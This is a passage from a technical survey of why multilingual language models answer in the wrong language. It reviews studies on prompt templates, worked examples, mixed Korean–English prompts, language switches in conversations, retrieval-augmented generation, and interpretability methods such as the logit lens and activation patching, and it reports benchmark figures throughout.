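The source text and the names of the two languages stayed the same in every prompt, which probably explains much of the models' success. A prompt that contains "German", "English" and a German sentence still strongly suggests translation, however garbled the other words are. The results don't show what happens when a user misspells the name of the target language.

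The choice of prompt mattered more than most of the realistic mistakes. The best prompt varied by model. One short prompt gave the best results for EuroLLM and Qwen2.5, but led Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce more off-target translations. A prompt tested on one model may therefore not keep another in the right language.

### How much the template matters

Base models can be extremely sensitive to the prompt template. Zhang, Haddow and Birch compared six templates for GLM-130B on 100 sentences in each of six directions between English, German and Chinese. The table shows each template's average COMET score and its wording for English to Chinese. This older version of COMET uses a different scale from the one in the previous section, and poor output can score below zero.

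| Template | Average COMET |
|---|---|
| English: [text] Chinese: | 38.8 |
| English: [text] Translate to Chinese: | 20.8 |
| English: [text] Translate from English to Chinese: | −27.1 |
| [text] Translate to Chinese: | −87.6 |
| [text] Chinese: | −88.6 |
| [text] Translate from English to Chinese: | −113.8 |

The three worst templates have no language label before the source text. Adding that label raised the score by 87 to 127 points, depending on the rest of the template. The label probably helps because two labels make the prompt look like a bilingual document, in which a translation normally follows the second label.

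More explicit instructions did not help. Among the templates with a source label, the one without the word "translate" scored highest and the one with the fullest instruction scored lowest. This result is less surprising for GLM-130B, a base model, than it would be for a chatbot.

Adding just a line break after the source text lowered the best template's score from 38.8 to 31.2 but raised the score of "English: [text] Translate from English to Chinese:" from −27.1 to −6.9.

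These scores measure overall translation quality, so they don't show how often the output was in the wrong language. An empty output, a copied source sentence or a bad translation would also lower them. But the differences are large enough to suggest that some templates often failed to produce a translation at all.

### Stating the language clearly

A model can follow a language request more easily when the request is in a separate sentence. Marchisio and colleagues compared LPRs in the cross-lingual setting for prompts that started or ended with a sentence such as "Reply in French" and prompts that named the language within another instruction, such as "Write an essay in Korean".

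| Model | Separate, at the start | Separate, at the end | Within another instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | 86.7% | 85.1% | 69.0% |
| Command R+ | 94.4% | 95.2% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4 | 93.0% | 95.0% | 91.7% |

The separate sentence helped Command R a great deal and the stronger models only slightly. Its position made little difference. Adding it takes almost no effort, but it isn't enough, since even GPT-4 still failed on at least 5 percent of the prompts.

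Writing the whole prompt in the target language can have a much larger effect. In *A Paradigm Shift in Machine Translation*, Xu, Kim and colleagues (2023) used the base model Llama 2 13B to translate from English. With an English prompt, it scored 0.87 BLEU into Czech and 0.59 into Russian, meaning almost nothing matched the reference translations. When it should have translated a sentence about a wall charger into Russian, it instead wrote an English comment about closing an off-topic question, apparently the kind of text found on programming forums.

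When the researchers wrote the prompt in the target language, the scores rose to 20.80 for Czech and 22.66 for Russian. The smaller Llama 2 7B scored about 16 in each language with the original English prompt. Both results indicate that the larger model could already translate into Czech and Russian. It failed because of how it continued the English prompt.

The remedy did not work for Icelandic, where the score fell from 2.36 to 2.05. Further training raised it to more than 26, so the model had probably known too little Icelandic for any prompt to help. The German score nearly doubled, from 13.69 to 25.91, and the Chinese score, already 30.00, rose by less than two points.

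COMET showed much less of the change, rising only from 68.57 to 81.82 for Czech. Neither metric measures the share of translations in the wrong language, but BLEU's increase from 0.87 to 20.80 is hard to explain unless most of the original outputs had failed completely.

A prompt in the target language is not always best. When Zhang, Haddow and Birch translated their templates into German and Chinese, GLM-130B's best template scored 38.8 in English, 14.8 in Chinese and −26.2 in German, averaged over all six translation directions. The Chinese version did improve translation into Chinese. German, which scored worst, was not one of the model's main training languages. Whether a target-language prompt helps seems to depend on how well the model handles instructions in that language, which is a serious limitation for the languages that most need help.

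Warning a model about language confusion hardly helps. *Language Confusion Gate* tried a prompt that defined the problem, told the model to avoid it, and showed a Korean sentence containing the English word "yard" next to a corrected version. The share of Qwen3-8B's translations with Chinese or Japanese characters fell only from 4.5 to 4.2 percent. Unlike Llama 2, which failed to translate, Qwen3-8B was already writing almost entirely in the right language, and a clearer request does little to stop a model from occasionally picking a wrong token.

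### When worked examples help and when they backfire

Worked examples can show a base model what to do. Marchisio and colleagues translated five English requests and their answers into other languages with Google Translate, then gave Command R Base examples in languages other than the one it had to write. The model could learn from these examples that an answer should follow each request, but it could not find the right language by copying them. For the tuned model, Command R, the researchers presented one example as an earlier exchange in the conversation.

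| Model and prompt | Monolingual LPR | Cross-lingual LPR |
|---|---|---|
| Command R Base | 86.2% | 1.1% |
| With a question-and-answer template | 85.3% | 20.9% |
| With the template and one example | 94.1% | 90.7% |
| With the template and five examples | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| Command R | 98.6% | 68.1% |
| With one example | 68.3% | 82.9% |

In the cross-lingual setting, most of the base model's improvement came from the first example. A base model given only an English request tends to continue in English, even if the request asks for French. If the prompt includes an example where the answer switches language as instructed, switching becomes a natural way to continue. With five examples, the base model passed more cross-lingual prompts than GPT-4o did with none.

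The same method made Command R much worse in the monolingual setting. There, the user's request is the only clue to the expected language, and an earlier exchange in a different language conflicts with it. Marchisio and colleagues conclude that Command R has difficulty with examples in other languages. An example in the user's language might avoid the problem, but they did not test this.

In the cross-lingual setting, where the prompt named the language, the example helped Command R, especially when the language appeared within another instruction. In that case, the LPR rose from 69.0 to 80.6 percent, even though the example gave its language instruction separately and so didn't match the prompt's wording.

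Examples also helped Llama 2 13B about as much as a prompt in the target language. One example raised its BLEU scores to 20.77 for Czech and 22.32 for Russian, and using five added little. Icelandic remained a problem, with a best score of 3.04 when examples were included.

The results for GLM-130B are more mixed. On the full test set drawn from Wikimedia text, its average COMET score rose from 33.9 without examples to 48.3 with one random example and 51.1 with five. But in the smaller experiments, one example often gave worse results than none, even on average, and five well-chosen examples could work better than twenty.

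Much of the benefit came from translation into Chinese, where examples made the model less likely to write traditional characters and garbled symbols. One example raised the German-to-Chinese score from 2.8 to 47.2, but the Chinese-to-German score only from 10.1 to 11.8. Translating the Chinese into English first and then into German worked better, scoring 25.3.

The examples had to be real translations. When Zhang, Haddow and Birch paired sentences at random, the results got worse, and adding more of these pairs generally did more harm. Text in only one language also hurt, but rough translations that GLM-130B had made itself helped.

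### The language of the examples

Someone who needs an answer in Bengali may have examples only in English or another language. In cross-lingual in-context learning, a model picks up a task from examples in one language and carries it out in another, without further training. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) tested how the example language affects accuracy and language confusion in six models with 4 billion parameters or fewer, using four examples in each prompt.

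The researchers measured accuracy on seven tasks with fixed answers, such as classifying a text by topic. Examples in the target language gave the best results in only about 24 percent of cases, and English examples gave the worst in about 16 percent. Examples in Thai, Telugu and Bengali were among the most useful, although the models performed relatively poorly on tasks in those languages.

Examples in the target language are still a reasonable default when nobody can test the alternatives. Each task covered between 7 and 18 languages, so a language picked at random would be the best one only about 6 to 14 percent of the time. Examples in the target language were the best choice more often than that.

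In one study, researchers ran the language confusion benchmark by Marchisio and colleagues with prompt examples in each of its 15 languages. Confusion was greater when the target language had a non-Latin script. But examples in these languages caused less confusion in other languages than examples in Latin-script languages did. A developer choosing between Spanish and Japanese examples for a third language might therefore do better with Japanese.

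That advice needs testing on the model in question. The researchers also found that languages that cause more confusion when used in examples tend to suffer more confusion as targets, with a correlation of 0.63. This is hard to reconcile with the result for scripts, which points the other way, and the researchers do not explain the difference.

Choosing a related example language did not reliably help. The correlation between confusion and the similarity of the two languages was below 0.3 for every model. The amount of training data available for a language did not predict confusion well either. Confusion patterns also varied more between models than accuracy patterns did, so a developer who finds a good example language for Llama may have to search again for Qwen.

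## Which language should a model use when nobody has said?

A question in Korean normally calls for an answer in Korean, even if the user doesn't say so. But multilingual people often mix two languages in one request. *OLA* examines 335 real chatbot conversations that mix Korean and English. Only 45 specified the language of the answer, and many of those were translation requests. In the rest, the right language depends on what we can reasonably assume the user expects.

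The expected language is often obvious to a person. Someone who pastes in an English draft and asks in Korean for corrections wants corrected English, but someone who asks in Korean what the draft means wants an explanation in Korean. Both requests contain the same two languages, so a model has to work out the answer's language from the task.

### Asking people what they expect

The simpler half of the OLA benchmark consists of questions in one language with a few phrases from the other, such as "What is the reason for doing a 워밍업 세트 before the main 운동?" The Korean words mean "warm-up set" and "exercise", but the grammar is English. Linguists call the language that supplies the grammar the matrix language.

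Three native English speakers and three native Korean speakers, all with at least a basic command of the other language, judged the prompts. They imagined they had written each prompt and chose whether they would expect a reply in English, Korean or either language. They also rated how much a reply in the wrong language would bother them. "Uncomfortable" meant they would accept it but specify the language next time, and "critical" meant they would reject it and ask again.

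The researchers kept a prompt if at least two people agreed on the expected language, which left 258 English questions and 279 Korean ones. People rated a mismatch as uncomfortable or critical for more than 92 percent of the prompts.

In the harder half, the instruction is in one language and the text is in the other. The judges expected the answer in the instruction's language for tasks such as summarizing or explaining, and in the text's language for editing or continuing a text.

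In a pilot, judges often disagreed about which language to expect in response to requests like "Write an essay about...", and their answers depended on whether the word "essay" was in English or Korean. The researchers turned these requests into questions and dropped prompts on which too few people agreed. OLA therefore covers mostly clear cases, which makes the models' mistakes harder to excuse.

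### Models lean away from English

On the simpler half, the five models tested answered in the expected language 61 to 86 percent of the time. On the harder half, they did so 58 to 68 percent of the time. All five were nearly perfect when the prompt named the language, so they could write both languages but were failing to infer which one the user wanted.

Most of the mistakes were on English questions with phrases from another language, which the models often answered in that other language. On the simpler Korean questions with English phrases, every model answered in Korean at least 97 percent of the time. The table shows how often the models correctly answered the English questions in English. The researchers added the Chinese and Indonesian prompts to see whether the problem was specific to Korean, and did not collect people's expectations for those prompts.

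| Model | Korean phrases | Chinese phrases | Indonesian phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.7% | 36.5% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.4% | 8.8% | 16.9% |
| EXAONE 4 (LG) | 52.3% | 67.7% | 68.0% |
| OLMo 3.1 (Ai2) | 57.4% | 32.5% | 31.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 Instruct | 75.2% | 79.4% | 44.4% |

This is the reverse of the pull towards English in the earlier studies. The researchers suggest this may be because training examples with mixed-language prompts mostly have non-English answers.

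The models' choice of answer language followed superficial features of the prompt. They became more likely to answer an English question in Korean as the share of Korean letters in it rose. They were also significantly more likely to answer in the language of the last word, whatever its role in the sentence, but the first word had no such effect. These are correlations, but they are consistent with models responding to which scripts are present rather than to which language supplies the grammar.

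Some answers switched languages partway through. GPT-5.1 was given an English question about advances in artificial intelligence with a few Korean nouns in it. It wrote its first sentence in English and then continued in Korean.

### What reduced the errors

Naming the language works, but it puts the burden on the user. The researchers tried three ways to avoid that.

They first added a rule to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) telling the models to answer in the matrix language. On English questions with Korean phrases, this raised Gemini 3 Pro's pass rate from 21.7 to 96.5 percent, and four worked examples brought it to 98.8 percent. The same rule lowered Qwen 2.5's rate from 75.2 to 26.0 percent, and the examples lowered it further, to 2.7 percent. GPT-5.1 improved to 41.5 percent with the rule but fell to 16.7 percent with the examples. A prompt that fixes one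 model may therefore not help another.

Asking the models to choose a language before answering also didn't help consistently, and most did worse on the simpler prompts. On average, more than 92 percent of the answers were in the language the model had chosen, so the mistake was usually in the choice of language.

Further training gave moderate gains. The researchers made 1,079 pairs of answers to mixed-language prompts, one in the matrix language and one not, and trained OLMo 3.1 to prefer the first. Its pass rate on English questions with Korean phrases rose from 57.4 to 66.3 percent. With Chinese phrases, which were absent from the training pairs, it rose from 32.5 to 49.1 percent. On the harder prompts, the rate rose from 77.8 to 84.0 percent for Korean instructions about English texts, but fell from 47.9 to 43.8 percent for English instructions about Korean texts. The training pairs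 rewarded answers in the matrix language, but the matrix language doesn't indicate whether a user wants a text edited or explained.

### When the user switches language

A user may also switch languages partway through a conversation. Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova tested this in *Query-Following vs Context-Anchoring* (2026), using 182 conversations of 3 to 19 turns from a benchmark that checks whether models remember earlier details and instructions. They translated the conversations into German, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic, and changed the language only at the user's final message. The table shows how often each model replied in the language of that message.

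| Model | From English to another language | From another language to English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.6% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.3% | 73.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.3% | 51.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.1% | 7.7% |
| Command R+ | 89.3% | 0.8% |

When a user switched from English to another language, all five models usually switched too. When the user returned to English, GPT-5 nearly always did the same, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Command R+ nearly always continued in the earlier language. Gemini 3 Pro returned to English in 82 percent of the shortest conversations but only 61 percent of the longest, so the amount of earlier text seems to affect whether it switches.

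Kim and colleagues describe GPT-5 as query-following and Claude and Command R+ as context-anchoring. The second label fits only half of the results, because a model that kept to the established language would also have stayed in English. Switches between other languages complicate it further, since Claude followed 81 percent of switches from Spanish to Arabic but only 19 percent from Arabic to Spanish. Claude appears to favor some languages over others and to disfavor English, much as in OLA.

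The replies were about as good after a switch as before. Claude met the task's criterion in 48.5 percent of conversations held entirely in the other language and 49.9 percent of those that ended in English. GPT-5's score dropped the most, from 58.7 to 52.5 percent. Scores could vary by a few points between runs, and the researchers found no significant loss of accuracy. The models evidently understood the English message even when they didn't answer in English.

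Kim and colleagues then added the system prompt "Always respond in the language of the user's most recent message." Claude's rate of returning to English went from 7.7 to 7.1 percent, and Command R+ stayed below 1 percent. This is more serious than the original result because the model is now disobeying the developer, whereas staying in Spanish without the instruction is a debatable choice. The researchers did not test a final message that names English. The models in OLA were very good at following that kind of request, so a user who adds "in English, please" may well get a reply in English.

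### Follow the user or keep to the conversation?

The main argument for replying in the language of the latest message is that it is the most recent evidence of what the user wants. A person who deliberately switches to English and keeps getting Spanish has to ask for English or give up. Kim and colleagues also cite earlier research in which bilingual people preferred chatbots that matched their choice of language over several turns.

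But a switch may not be deliberate. Someone in the middle of a Spanish conversation might paste in an English error message and still want the explanation in Spanish. Continuity also matters if the replies form one document, such as a letter. Kim and colleagues suggest that models may keep to the earlier language because their developers trained them to be consistent and not to follow every change in the user's writing, although this is a guess.

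The case for following the language of the latest message is stronger in the situations that Kim and colleagues tested, because the final message was entirely in the new language, which is a much clearer signal than a pasted phrase. It is also hard to defend the models that stayed in Spanish or German on grounds of continuity, since they readily switched away from English. But always following the latest message would be a poor rule too, since the model would translate an English draft into Korean whenever a user asked in Korean for an edit.

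Users' preferences are still uncertain. OLA's judges rated single prompts, and Kim and colleagues did not ask users. The conversations were written in advance and machine-translated, whereas a live user might name a language after the first unwelcome reply.

### Answers drawn from foreign-language documents

Many chatbots search a collection of documents and write their answers from what they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In international customer service, the documents are often only in English, as *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) points out, while customers ask in their own languages. The answer should almost certainly be in the language of the question, because the customer did not choose the language of the documents and may never see them.

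Li, Xu and Xie (2025), in *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how much the documents interfere. They translated questions, instructions, worked examples and documents into English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian, then changed only the language of the documents. The prompt told the model to answer in the question's language. On one set of Chinese questions, Llama 3 8B answered in Chinese this often:

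| Language of the documents | Answers in Chinese |
|---|---|
| Chinese | 92.0% |
| Russian | 79.5% |
| Arabic | 77.7% |
| English | 68.4% |

English documents caused the most wrong-language answers, but even with Russian or Arabic documents, most of the wrong-language answers were in English. When Llama answered another set of Chinese questions from Russian documents, 98 percent of its wrong-language answers were in English. There were exceptions, such as Qwen2.5 7B, which gave only 24 percent of its wrong-language answers in English when it answered Arabic questions from Russian documents.

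Many of the answers were still correct. Li and colleagues also found that the most common problem in wrong-language answers, at roughly 55 to 74 percent, was the spelling or script of a name. A reader may hardly mind an English name in a Chinese answer, so the figures probably include many cases less serious than an answer entirely in English.

English speakers can also get answers in the wrong language. *On the Consistency of Multilingual Context Utilization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) gave models a single passage to answer from. When the passage was in English, Cohere's Aya answered 70.4 percent of English questions correctly. When it was in another language, Aya answered only 32.7 percent correctly in English, and another 30.8 percent correctly but in the wrong language. For Japanese questions, the share answered correctly but in the wrong language was 11.7 percent. Li and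 colleagues, by contrast, found English the most resistant to interference. One possible reason for the difference is that the answers to such questions are often names, which a model can copy from the passage.

### Documents are only part of the cause

A low score with foreign documents doesn't prove that the documents caused it. *Language-Coupled Reinforcement Learning for Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Mo and colleagues, 2026) also measured the same models without documents. On one set of questions in 13 languages, Qwen2.5 3B answered in the user's language 72.3 percent of the time without documents and 66.3 percent with them. For Qwen3 8B, documents raised the rate from 66.8 to 74.2 percent. Training lifted both models to about 99 percent.

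In other tests, models drifted little even without special prompting. *Distill Where the Student Goes* paired biomedical questions with English passages, and the untuned Llama 3.2 3B still answered in the right language 96.3 percent of the time. A prompt designed to control the language raised this only to 96.9 percent. Indonesian scored lowest, at 87.7 percent, perhaps partly because fastText, the tool used to identify the language, can mistake it for Malay.

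Larger models also answer in the wrong language. In *XRAG*, Liu, Trenous and colleagues (2025) asked five models questions in German, Spanish, Chinese and Arabic about recent news, and supplied eight English articles with each question, two of which contained the answer. All five models sometimes replied in English, GPT-4o and Command R+ least often and Mistral Large most often. These replies counted as incorrect, which contributed to lower accuracy. Mistral Large scored 43.3 percent on the English versions of the questions and 18.9 percent on the Arabic ones. Replies in the wrong language became rare when half of the articles were in the user's language.

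However, mixing languages does not solve the problem by itself. In *Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive Task* (2025), models answered in the question's language less often when given documents in several languages, especially if the user's language had little training data. Translating the documents into a common language beforehand helped. In the XRAG test, the mix always included the user's own language, which may explain the better result.

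A developer can also change which documents the model sees. In *MLAIRE*, Jang, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5 7B the same passage either in English or in the language of the question. Answers were more accurate and more likely to be in the user's language when the passage was in that language too. But search software doesn't always put that version first. In one test with every passage available in 12 languages, the search model multilingual-e5-large ranked the version in the user's language above its translations 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 51.5 percent for pplx-embed-v1-4b. Both models nearly always included it in their top 20 results, so reordering those results could remove much of the mismatch.

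That only works if a version in the user's language exists, and that version may not be the best source on the subject. Jang and colleagues note that bilingual users may be equally happy with documents in another language, or prefer them if the information is better. These users might still want the answer in the language of the question.

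## Where inside the model is the output language decided?

Researchers have not found a single place that determines a language model's output language. In models trained mostly on English, an English-like signal appears around the middle of the network, and the requested language usually replaces it in the later layers. Experiments that change a model's internal state and check whether the output changes provide stronger evidence than experiments that only observe that state.

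### Layers and the logit lens

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each token starts out as a vector (a long list of numbers), and every layer adds another vector to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream:

$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + f_j\left(h_1^{(j-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(j-1)}\right)$$

$h_i^{(j)}$ is the vector at token *i* after layer *j*, and $f_j$ is what that layer adds. What it adds depends on token *i* and all the tokens before it, so a language named early in the prompt can affect the vector at the end of the prompt. After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary by how well it matches the final vector, then converts these scores, called logits, into probabilities.

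The vectors have the same number of entries in every layer, so researchers can apply the scoring step to vectors from a middle layer as if they came from the last. This technique, called the logit lens, gives a rough idea of what the model would write if the remaining layers did nothing.

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens on Meta's Llama 2, whose training text was about 90 percent English and only 0.13 percent Chinese. One prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then asked for the Chinese for "fleur". The last layer correctly gave 花, but the middle layers gave "flower", although the prompt contained no English.

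The researchers chose words that are single tokens in both Chinese and English, which let them track the two probabilities directly. In the largest Llama 2, which has 80 layers, translation into Chinese went through three phases:

- In layers 1 to 40, the probabilities were spread almost evenly over the whole vocabulary.
- In layers 41 to 70, the English word was the likelier of the two.
- In layers 71 to 80, the Chinese word took over.

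French, German and Russian showed a similar pattern, and so did a task where the model filled in a missing word. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of the Chinese version rose alongside that of the English one. The researchers suggest tokenization may explain this. All their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 13 percent of the Russian ones, and the detour through English seemed weaker where a language had its own tokens.

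### Does the model think in English?

One interpretation is that the model translates its input into English, works out the answer and translates it back. Wendler and colleagues prefer another, in which the middle layers represent concepts that belong to no particular language. In their view, these concepts lie closer to English words because the model saw so much English in training.

Their main argument is that most of a middle-layer vector doesn't directly affect the next token. Their measure of how closely a vector lines up with the vocabulary stayed at around 20 percent in Llama 2 until layer 70, then rose to 30 percent. The logit lens shows only the part of the vector that lines up with the vocabulary, and it shows that part as tokens, so a concept slightly closer to "flower" than to 花 would look like English.

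Word order also suggests that the model does not compose an English phrase first. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) applied the logit lens to Llama 3 8B as it translated "the red apple" from German into French, which puts the noun first ("pomme rouge"). At the point where "pomme" should come next, the middle layers favored "apple" over "red", so the word was English but already in French order. A model that had composed the English phrase first would more likely have started with "red".

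The same study found no English signal in the middle layers of mGPT, a model trained on a balanced mix of languages. Translation evidently doesn't require an English stage, and the bias toward English probably comes from the training data. But the study also cites work by Schut and colleagues in which injecting English representations improved a model's performance, so an intermediate English stage may sometimes help.

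Shared concepts with an English bias seem the better explanation overall. Under either explanation, the later layers have to move the model away from English, and the model could answer in the wrong language if they fail. The logit lens can't confirm this because it doesn't change anything in the model.

### Copying an internal state into another run

Activation patching is a causal test in which researchers run a model on two prompts, copy a vector from the first run into the same place in the second, and let the second run continue. If the second run's output changes, the copied vector must contain something that affects the output.

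The most detailed map so far comes from Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*. They worked mainly with Gemma-3-4b, a 34-layer base model from Google, and proceeded as follows:

1. They found sentences that the model translated well in one direction and badly in another. The two directions could differ in source language, target language or both.
2. They ran the successful translation and saved the vector at the last token of the prompt, the colon after the name of the target language.
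3. They ran the failing translation and replaced its vector at that position, in one layer only, just before the model wrote its first token.
4. They let the model finish without further changes, and measured the language and quality of the output.
5. They repeated this for 18 of the 34 layers.

A vector from a successful run might supply the output language, the meaning of the sentence, or both. To find out which, Qian and Scherrer compared four kinds of donor (the vector they inserted).

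| Donor | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Matched | The successful run of the same sentence |
| Shuffled | The successful run of a different sentence |
| Mean | The average of all the successful runs |
| Mean difference | The average successful vector minus the average failing one, added to the existing vector |

Only the matched donor contains the meaning of the particular sentence, so if a shuffled donor works equally well, the effect can't depend on that meaning.

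In six comparisons, the successful run translated into English and the failing run was supposed to produce another language. Patching had almost no effect before layer 15. Between layers 15 and 16, patching from any of the four donors suddenly switched the output toward English. The table shows how much closer the output came to the English reference, in points of chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts shared words.

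| Donor | Gain at layer 15 | Gain at layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Shuffled | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Mean | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Mean difference | 6.7 | 29.4 |

With matched donors, 68 to 94 percent of the outputs ended up in English, depending on the language pair. The donor sentence made no measurable difference at layer 16, so the vector there contains a general signal for English.

Content appeared one layer later. Qian and Scherrer tested this with seven comparisons in which both runs had the same target language, so patching could improve the translation but not switch its language. At layer 17, the matched donor raised quality by 1.8 points and the shuffled donor lowered it by 2.4. The result was clearer on a multiple-choice reading test, where accuracy with the matched donor rose from 22 percent at layer 16 to 71 percent at layer 17, while accuracy with the shuffled and mean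 donors stayed near the 25 percent expected from guessing.

Donors from translations into languages other than English mostly took effect at layers 22 to 24, and they changed fewer outputs. Patching switched up to 44 percent of intended Khmer translations to Chinese, but only 12 percent of Nynorsk (a written form of Norwegian) to Swedish and 8 percent of Ukrainian to Russian. The estimate that the final choice of language happens at layer 24 is therefore less certain than the earlier ones, and for closely related languages it depends on the few outputs that switched. The prompt still named the original target language at other positions, which may have overridden the patch.

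Logit lens results also suggest that the output language is decided in late layers. During translation from English into Russian, the probability of Cyrillic text stayed at 5 to 10 percent through layer 23, then rose to 38 percent at layer 24 and 97 percent at layer 33. The results are also consistent with English being a default. During translation into Nynorsk, the probability of English function words rose from about 1 percent at layer 16 to 47 percent at layer 22, then fell to 3 percent by layer 33. Patching with donors from English translations shows that a signal for English can determine the output language. The claim that this signal arises even when the prompt requests another language rests more on the logit lens, which provides only correlational evidence.

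The order was the same in two other base models:

| | Gemma-3-4b | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| English signal | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Final target language | 24 | 28 | 24 |

The stages were less distinct in Llama, where the English signal built up gradually from layer 10 and the matched donor already had a slight advantage at layer 13. Qian and Scherrer did not test instruction-tuned models, so the map may not apply exactly to chatbots.

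### What sparse features could not explain

Researchers often try to break a model's vectors into parts that people can understand. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates each vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature has one recognizable meaning, such as "French text".

Qian and Scherrer looked for features behind the switch to English in Gemma. When they removed features for the original language, added features for English, or did both, 0 to 5 percent of outputs were in English, the same as without any intervention. Replacing the whole vector with one from a donor produced English in 76 to 97 percent. The 50 most relevant features captured 80 percent of the difference between successful and failing runs at layer 13, but only about half at layers 15 and 16, where the switch happens.

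With closely related languages, the opposite happened. At layers 24 and 25, 50 features captured 91 to 95 percent of the difference between Ukrainian and Russian, or between Nynorsk and Swedish, but changing them did not switch the output. Features that clearly distinguish two languages may therefore have no effect on the output at the position where researchers find them.

The features also did not explain why the mean donor scored higher than the matched one from layer 20. Qian and Scherrer suspected that the matched donor's sentence-specific content was interfering with the model's own, but removing those features from the matched donor made the output worse, by 18.5 points at layer 28. The mean donor's advantage did not appear on a second quality metric, xCOMET, so the advantage may only concern wording.

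These failures are only weak evidence that no suitable features exist, because the autoencoders for Qwen and Llama reproduced those models' vectors poorly. Fidelity was 45 to 73 percent for Qwen and 26 to 55 percent for Llama, compared with 90 to 96 percent for Gemma.

### Word order, language and meaning

*Separating Syntax from Language* used patching to split translation up further. In its main example, Llama 3 8B translates "I saw the green car" into French, and the donor comes from a translation of "I saw the red chair" into Dutch. In these sentences, the noun comes before the adjective in French but after it in Dutch, so the next word shows which parts of the donor took effect.

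| Layer patched | Next word | What came from the donor |
|---|---|---|
| Before layer 14 | *voiture* (French, "car") | Nothing |
| From layer 14 | *verte* (French, "green") | Word order |
| From layer 17 | *groene* (Dutch, "green") | Word order and language |
| From layer 19 | *rode* (Dutch, "red") | Word order, language and meaning |

This order held in eight of nine cases across three models and three kinds of sentence. But word order alone usually had a modest effect, and a negligible one in mGPT.

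Here the language is decided before the meaning, whereas in Qian and Scherrer's map the final language comes last. The two results may be compatible, since both studies found that some language signal precedes content. In Qian and Scherrer's map, widely used languages in the Latin alphabet also switched early, at about the same layers as English, and French and Dutch may behave the same way. The studies also measured content differently, one by a single word and the other by the quality of a whole translation.

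### Right answers in the wrong language

If a model works out an answer and chooses a language at different stages, it could succeed at one and fail at the other. In *LINGUAMAP*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in Qwen3-32B and Bloom-7.1B, an older multilingual model, using general-knowledge questions (MMLU), maths problems (MGSM) and reading questions (XQuAD). Some prompts were entirely in the question's language. Mixed-language prompts combined English instructions with a question in another language, and the MMLU examples printed in the paper included an instruction to reason and answer in the question's language. In the table, "consistency" is the share of responses in the expected language, and "score" is accuracy or, for XQuAD, overlap with the correct answer.

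| Test and prompt | Qwen consistency | Qwen score | Bloom consistency | Bloom score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, one language | 45.2% | 51.8% | 68.0% | 15.8% |
| MMLU, mixed | 8.4% | 60.5% | 29.5% | 22.3% |
| MGSM, one language | 65.6% | 66.6% | 34.0% | 0.7% |
| MGSM, mixed | 6.8% | 57.0% | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| XQuAD, one language | 81.1% | 55.5% | 98.3% | 4.2% |
| XQuAD, mixed | 11.0% | 52.7% | 71.2% | 6.6% |

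Qwen often found the right answer but wrote in the wrong language, whereas Bloom could answer XQuAD questions in the right language but get almost all of them wrong.

Qwen's fall from 45.2 to 8.4 percent on MMLU overstates the effect of mixing languages, because only the first figure includes English questions, on which Qwen's consistency was 100 percent. For the same five languages, consistency fell from 34.2 to 8.4 percent. The drop came from Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, because Qwen used the right language in about 1 percent of Spanish and French responses or fewer even when the whole prompt was in that language. Since an MMLU answer is just a letter, these scores mostly reflect the language of the written reasoning, which some users may not care about.

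Adding incorrect English answer options to the XQuAD questions also caused problems. With these options, Qwen's consistency was 42.0 percent and its score was only 15.8 percent.

Tamo and colleagues then used the logit lens to look for the cause. English dominated in Qwen3-32B until about layer 55, after which the requested language gained ground. With mixed-language prompts, the requested language never recovered. Bloom showed no bias towards English. The researchers also compared the vectors for the same question in English and in other languages. In Qwen's middle layers, the similarity was about 0.99 for Spanish and French and just under 0.9 for Hindi, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. They concluded that early layers bring the languages' representations together, middle layers work on the task and late layers produce the output language.

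### Repairing only the last layers

That conclusion rested on correlations, but Tamo and colleagues also tested a fix based on it. They trained only the last layer of Bloom and the last few layers of Qwen. They used 2,500 business questions in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, with reasoning in the language of the question, and held back a fifth for validation. The table shows Qwen's results on other subjects, with mixed-language prompts.

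| Layers trained | MMLU consistency | MMLU accuracy | MGSM consistency | MGSM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 60.5% | 6.8% | 57.0% |
| All | 99.9% | 78.8% | 95.0% | 87.0% |
| Last few | 99.6% | 74.4% | 98.6% | 84.6% |
| Random selection | 98.3% | 1.7% | 53.8% | 0.0% |

Training only the last few layers worked nearly as well as training the whole model, although it changed just 1.5 billion of Qwen's 32 billion parameters. This is causal evidence that changing the late layers is enough to correct the output language. The error could still start in earlier layers, with the retrained late layers compensating for it.

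The comparison with random layers is weaker evidence than it first appears. Training those layers ruined the model's accuracy but still raised consistency on MMLU to 98.3 percent, so changes elsewhere in the network can evidently alter the output language too.

Tamo and colleagues also checked that the similarity between languages in the middle layers was the same after training. For the same prompts, it was bound to be, because changing the last layers can't affect the calculations in earlier layers.

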